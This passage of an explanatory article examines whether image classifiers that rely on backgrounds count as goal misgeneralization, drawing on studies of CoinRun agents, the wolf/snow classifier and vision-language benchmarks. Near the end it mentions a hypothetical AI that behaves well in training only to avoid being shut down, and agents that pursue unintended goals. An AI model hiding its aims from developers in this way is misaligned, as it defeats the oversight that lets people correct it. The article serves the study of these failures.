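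Replacing the original background with plain black, white or noise also lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Some of this drop may come from imperfectly cut-out objects, but it is consistent with the background-only result. A model that made no use of the background would probably make fewer mistakes with cows on beaches but more with cows in pastures, especially when the animal is blurred or partly hidden.

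The background should matter more when the object is harder to see, as in the earlier calculation with a weak shape cue. COVAR supports this. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects in their scenes, the CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%.

People use context too. The psychologists Davenport and Potter reported in 2004 that people who saw a photograph briefly were better at naming its main object when the setting suited it. Bomatter and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021 with simulated household scenes in which some objects were out of place. Some sensitivity to background is therefore not a sign of a defect. Bersch and colleagues did not test people on their images, so it is unknown whether people would lose more or less accuracy than the models did.

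### When the object is found but the answer is wrong

A model can detect an object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues studied this in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and combines information from them into one answer. They applied the model's final classification step to each patch separately to see which label each would receive.

The model was wrong on 42.8% of the 75,000 composites in this analysis. In about a third of these errors, at least 20 patches favoured the correct label. The correct label was nearly always among the model's top five, and was usually second.

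In these cases, the patches supporting the correct label often formed a tight cluster, while those supporting the wrong one were scattered. The researchers used this pattern to correct some errors. They swapped the top two labels when the scores were similar, the labels were not closely related, and the second label had the more compact cluster. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they had chosen the rule's thresholds using the same images. The same rule added only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other vision transformers.

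Patches exchange information inside the network, so a patch's label can reflect other parts of the image. The pasted objects covered about a tenth of the image, or roughly 20 patches, yet in the clearest correct answers an average of 142 patches favoured the object's label. It is therefore unclear whether the model detects the object but fails to use that information, or whether the background weakens the evidence earlier. Most of the extra errors at greater distances occurred when few or no patches favoured the correct label.

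### Models that answer questions about images

The models discussed so far choose from a list of labels. Newer systems combine image recognition with a language model and can answer open questions, so reasoning might help them overcome a misleading background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

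The researchers started with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading association. To check each one, they generated new images with and without the misleading feature, and kept the question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The best models answered 37.9% of the 124 remaining questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%.

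The low scores largely reflect how the questions were chosen. Each question has a wrong answer that had already misled GPT-4o, so a score below chance on this set does not mean that the models usually do worse than guessing. Background is only one of six categories of error, and more than two thirds of the questions involve a visually dominant object or objects that often appear together, such as ski poles that make a walker look like a skier.

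The models could partly correct for these associations. A warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated examples raised a smaller model's score on associations not in its training examples from 35.2% to 78.4%. But the accuracy of this model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which again suggests that the associations are often useful.

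The newest models in this test, o3 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. A more recent benchmark, ContraSense, uses generated images that defy common sense. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) report that the best commercial model they tested answered about 60% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 96.04% for people. Some images show objects in unlikely places, such as a boat in a bathroom, but others show black bananas or burning ice. The questions cover colours, numbers and positions as well as the names of objects. The overall score therefore cannot show how often such a model would fail to recognize a cow because it was on a beach.

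## Is a missed cow a case of goal misgeneralization?

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in a new setting. In a capability failure, the system performs badly. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Some researchers count image classifiers that rely on the background as examples of goal misgeneralization. The term fits some background errors well, but a missed cow on a beach is one of the weaker examples.

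### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns to take actions that earn a reward. On their definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting while its actions still look directed at something. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path: that it is pursuing some reward, and that it only has fixed reactions to what is in front of it.

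They tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One path led straight to the target's old position after the target had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path was goal-directed. Another path wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized route, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

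Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, who are not the group behind the simplicity-bias experiments, gave a definition for any learning system. It has two conditions:

- The system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further tuning.
- Without that tuning, its behaviour there does not fit the intended task but does fit some other task.

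The system does not need to have a goal represented inside it.

One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and kept losing points, scoring far worse than an agent that acted at random.

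### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

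Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. The researchers made the wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, and a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

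Varying the coin's position in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

Other tasks need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading feature was a dish that usually lay with the cheese, exceptions in 1% of mazes were enough. In Waterbirds, even 5% was not enough for ordinary training.

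### Wolves, huskies and snow

Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. Their examples include a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to report cancer when the photograph included a ruler, and a classifier that labeled huskies as wolves when there was snow. For the second, they describe the intended goal as "detect wolves" and the learned goal as "detect snow".

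In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the wolf classifier bad on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. Such layers mostly register edges, colours and textures, so the animal's shape was probably a weak clue as well. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

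Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier got a husky on snow and a wolf without snow wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had most influenced the answer, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

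This classifier fits Shah and colleagues' second condition well. It did badly at telling wolves from huskies when the snow was misleading, but it detected snow very well. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a classifier, because its makers chose the photographs to get this result.

### Which errors fit?

The main argument against calling a missed cow goal misgeneralization comes from the same paper by Shah and colleagues. They require the system's behaviour to stay coherent in the new setting, and they chose examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible on an unintended task. A missing label alone does not show coherent behaviour or good performance on another task. The table compares three classifiers that would all do well on photographs of cows in pastures.

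| Image | Detects cows | Detects pasture | Detects cows only in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | "cow" | "cow" | "cow" |
| Empty pasture | no "cow" | "cow" | no "cow" |
| Cow on a beach | "cow" | no "cow" | no "cow" |

The beach photograph can't distinguish the last two classifiers, so a missed cow is as consistent with a capability failure as with goal misgeneralization. A classifier that also reliably labels empty pastures "cow" is competently detecting pasture. Shane's sheep tags on empty fields are errors of this kind.

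A missed cow could still meet the first condition. The tagger would count as capable of the task, under Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, if a few extra photographs were enough to teach it to recognize cows on beaches. Nobody has reported testing the tagger in the 2018 paper this way.

Most measured background effects are also too small to justify describing a classifier's goal with a label like "detect snow". The CLIP model that did worse on polar bears without snow still recognized 71% of the polar bears on grass, but a snow detector would have missed nearly all of them.

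Shah and colleagues allow for such mixtures. One of their agents learned to collect shields and apples in short games that nearly always had monsters. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples, though it could have favored shields even more strongly. They place its goal partway along a spectrum between the intended goal and the wrong one. But if every partial bias counts as a goal somewhere on a spectrum, describing a bias as a goal adds little.

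### Does a classifier have a goal?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, distinguishes behavioural goal misgeneralization from cases where a system has actually learned a wrong goal. The examples known at the time established only the behavioural kind, because researchers could observe what the systems did but not what goal, if any, they had learned. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the Shah paper who was interviewed for the review, said that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar also notes that the distinction may not matter if capable systems behave as though they had the wrong goal.

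Attributing a goal to an agent can at least help predict an agent's behavior. The CoinRun agent takes a different route through every level, but assuming that it is trying to go right predicts where it will end up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on 108 agents that had learned to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores, even though nothing in the training required the agents to be this consistent.

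An image classifier takes one image, returns labels and stops, with no route to choose. Saying that its goal is to detect pasture therefore predicts nothing more than saying that it labels pastures as cows. Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they can roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works and the goal with understanding what earns reward, but a classifier has no comparable division.

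Hadshar uses the skin-lesion classifier to give another reason for doubt. A system that has learned to detect rulers will also be bad at detecting cancer on more varied images, so the wrong goal shows up as a capability failure. Developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so obviously. The worry about more advanced agents is that they would remain useful and convincing while pursuing a different goal.

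### What carries over to agents, and what does not

In both the cow example and CoinRun, if two rules give the same answers on all the training data, that data can't show which one the system has learned. The system learns whichever rule the training method favours, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more.

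Testing on more data of the same kind does not help, and can favour the worse system. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a version that left out many of the words useful only in that collection, such as authors' names. The first scored higher on similar posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on websites about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

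In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for systems that answer questions. One system might report what it believes, while another might give whatever answer its human judges would accept as true. If the judges make no mistakes during training, both can get perfect scores, so no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce the second kind of system. The cow problem is easier because anyone can look at a beach photograph and correct the label, whereas Friedl and colleagues consider facts that the developers can't observe.

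The analogy does not extend to planning, pursuing an outcome or deception. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad situations, while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. A cow classifier handles each image separately and does not pursue a later outcome, so its failure on beaches is not evidence that a system would hide its aims.

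### Finding rival rules

Some researchers use image classifiers as a small model of the problem. The HappyFaces benchmark consists of photographs of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the word. The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, some of which are ambiguous, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It has to use these to produce two classifiers, one that reads the face and one that reads the word, and a person can then say which was intended. The benchmark tests concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from a narrow training set to new situations.

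The benchmark is easier than the cow problem in one way, because its designers built in exactly two rules. Photographs of cows may support many more rules, based on grass, fences, light or pose, and a person would have to choose among them.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun. Their algorithm examined images from 50 levels with the coin moved, without any information about reward, and produced two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both goals, without a human choice, got the coin in 65.4%. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but their best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins,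 and the algorithm is proprietary.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to find the revealing cases during training. Their method favours levels with high regret, the gap between the reward the agent earns and the most it could have earned. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. In the corner maze, the regret-based methods worked when such levels made up 1% of the total, instead of about 10%. The approach resembles group DRO, but it depends on good estimates of regret. In a more complex game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs some revealing levels, or a way to create them, just as a cow classifier would need some photos of cows on beaches.

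Another option is to make the learned rule readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents agents that are decision trees, whose conditions a person can inspect. Its case study uses a small grid world in which the target is always in the top right corner during training. A person can read the tree to check whether the agent's decisions depend on the target at all.

An agent could also ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after running past the coin and reaching the wall. Asking at random moments worked better, and a method that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal state did only about as well as asking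 at random.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They trained two programs to decide when to request help, this time using levels with the coin moved. The program given the raw images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program given only the agent's internal state requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to be responding to ledges instead.

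A classifier that relies on pasture might have the same difficulty with an empty field, because the background would be familiar. A cow on a beach should be easier to flag as unfamiliar, because the classifier relies on the background, and the background has changed. The finding also makes CoinRun a less clear-cut case of goal misgeneralization. If the agent can't pick out the coin, its failure is partly one of recognition, like a classifier's failure to identify a cow.
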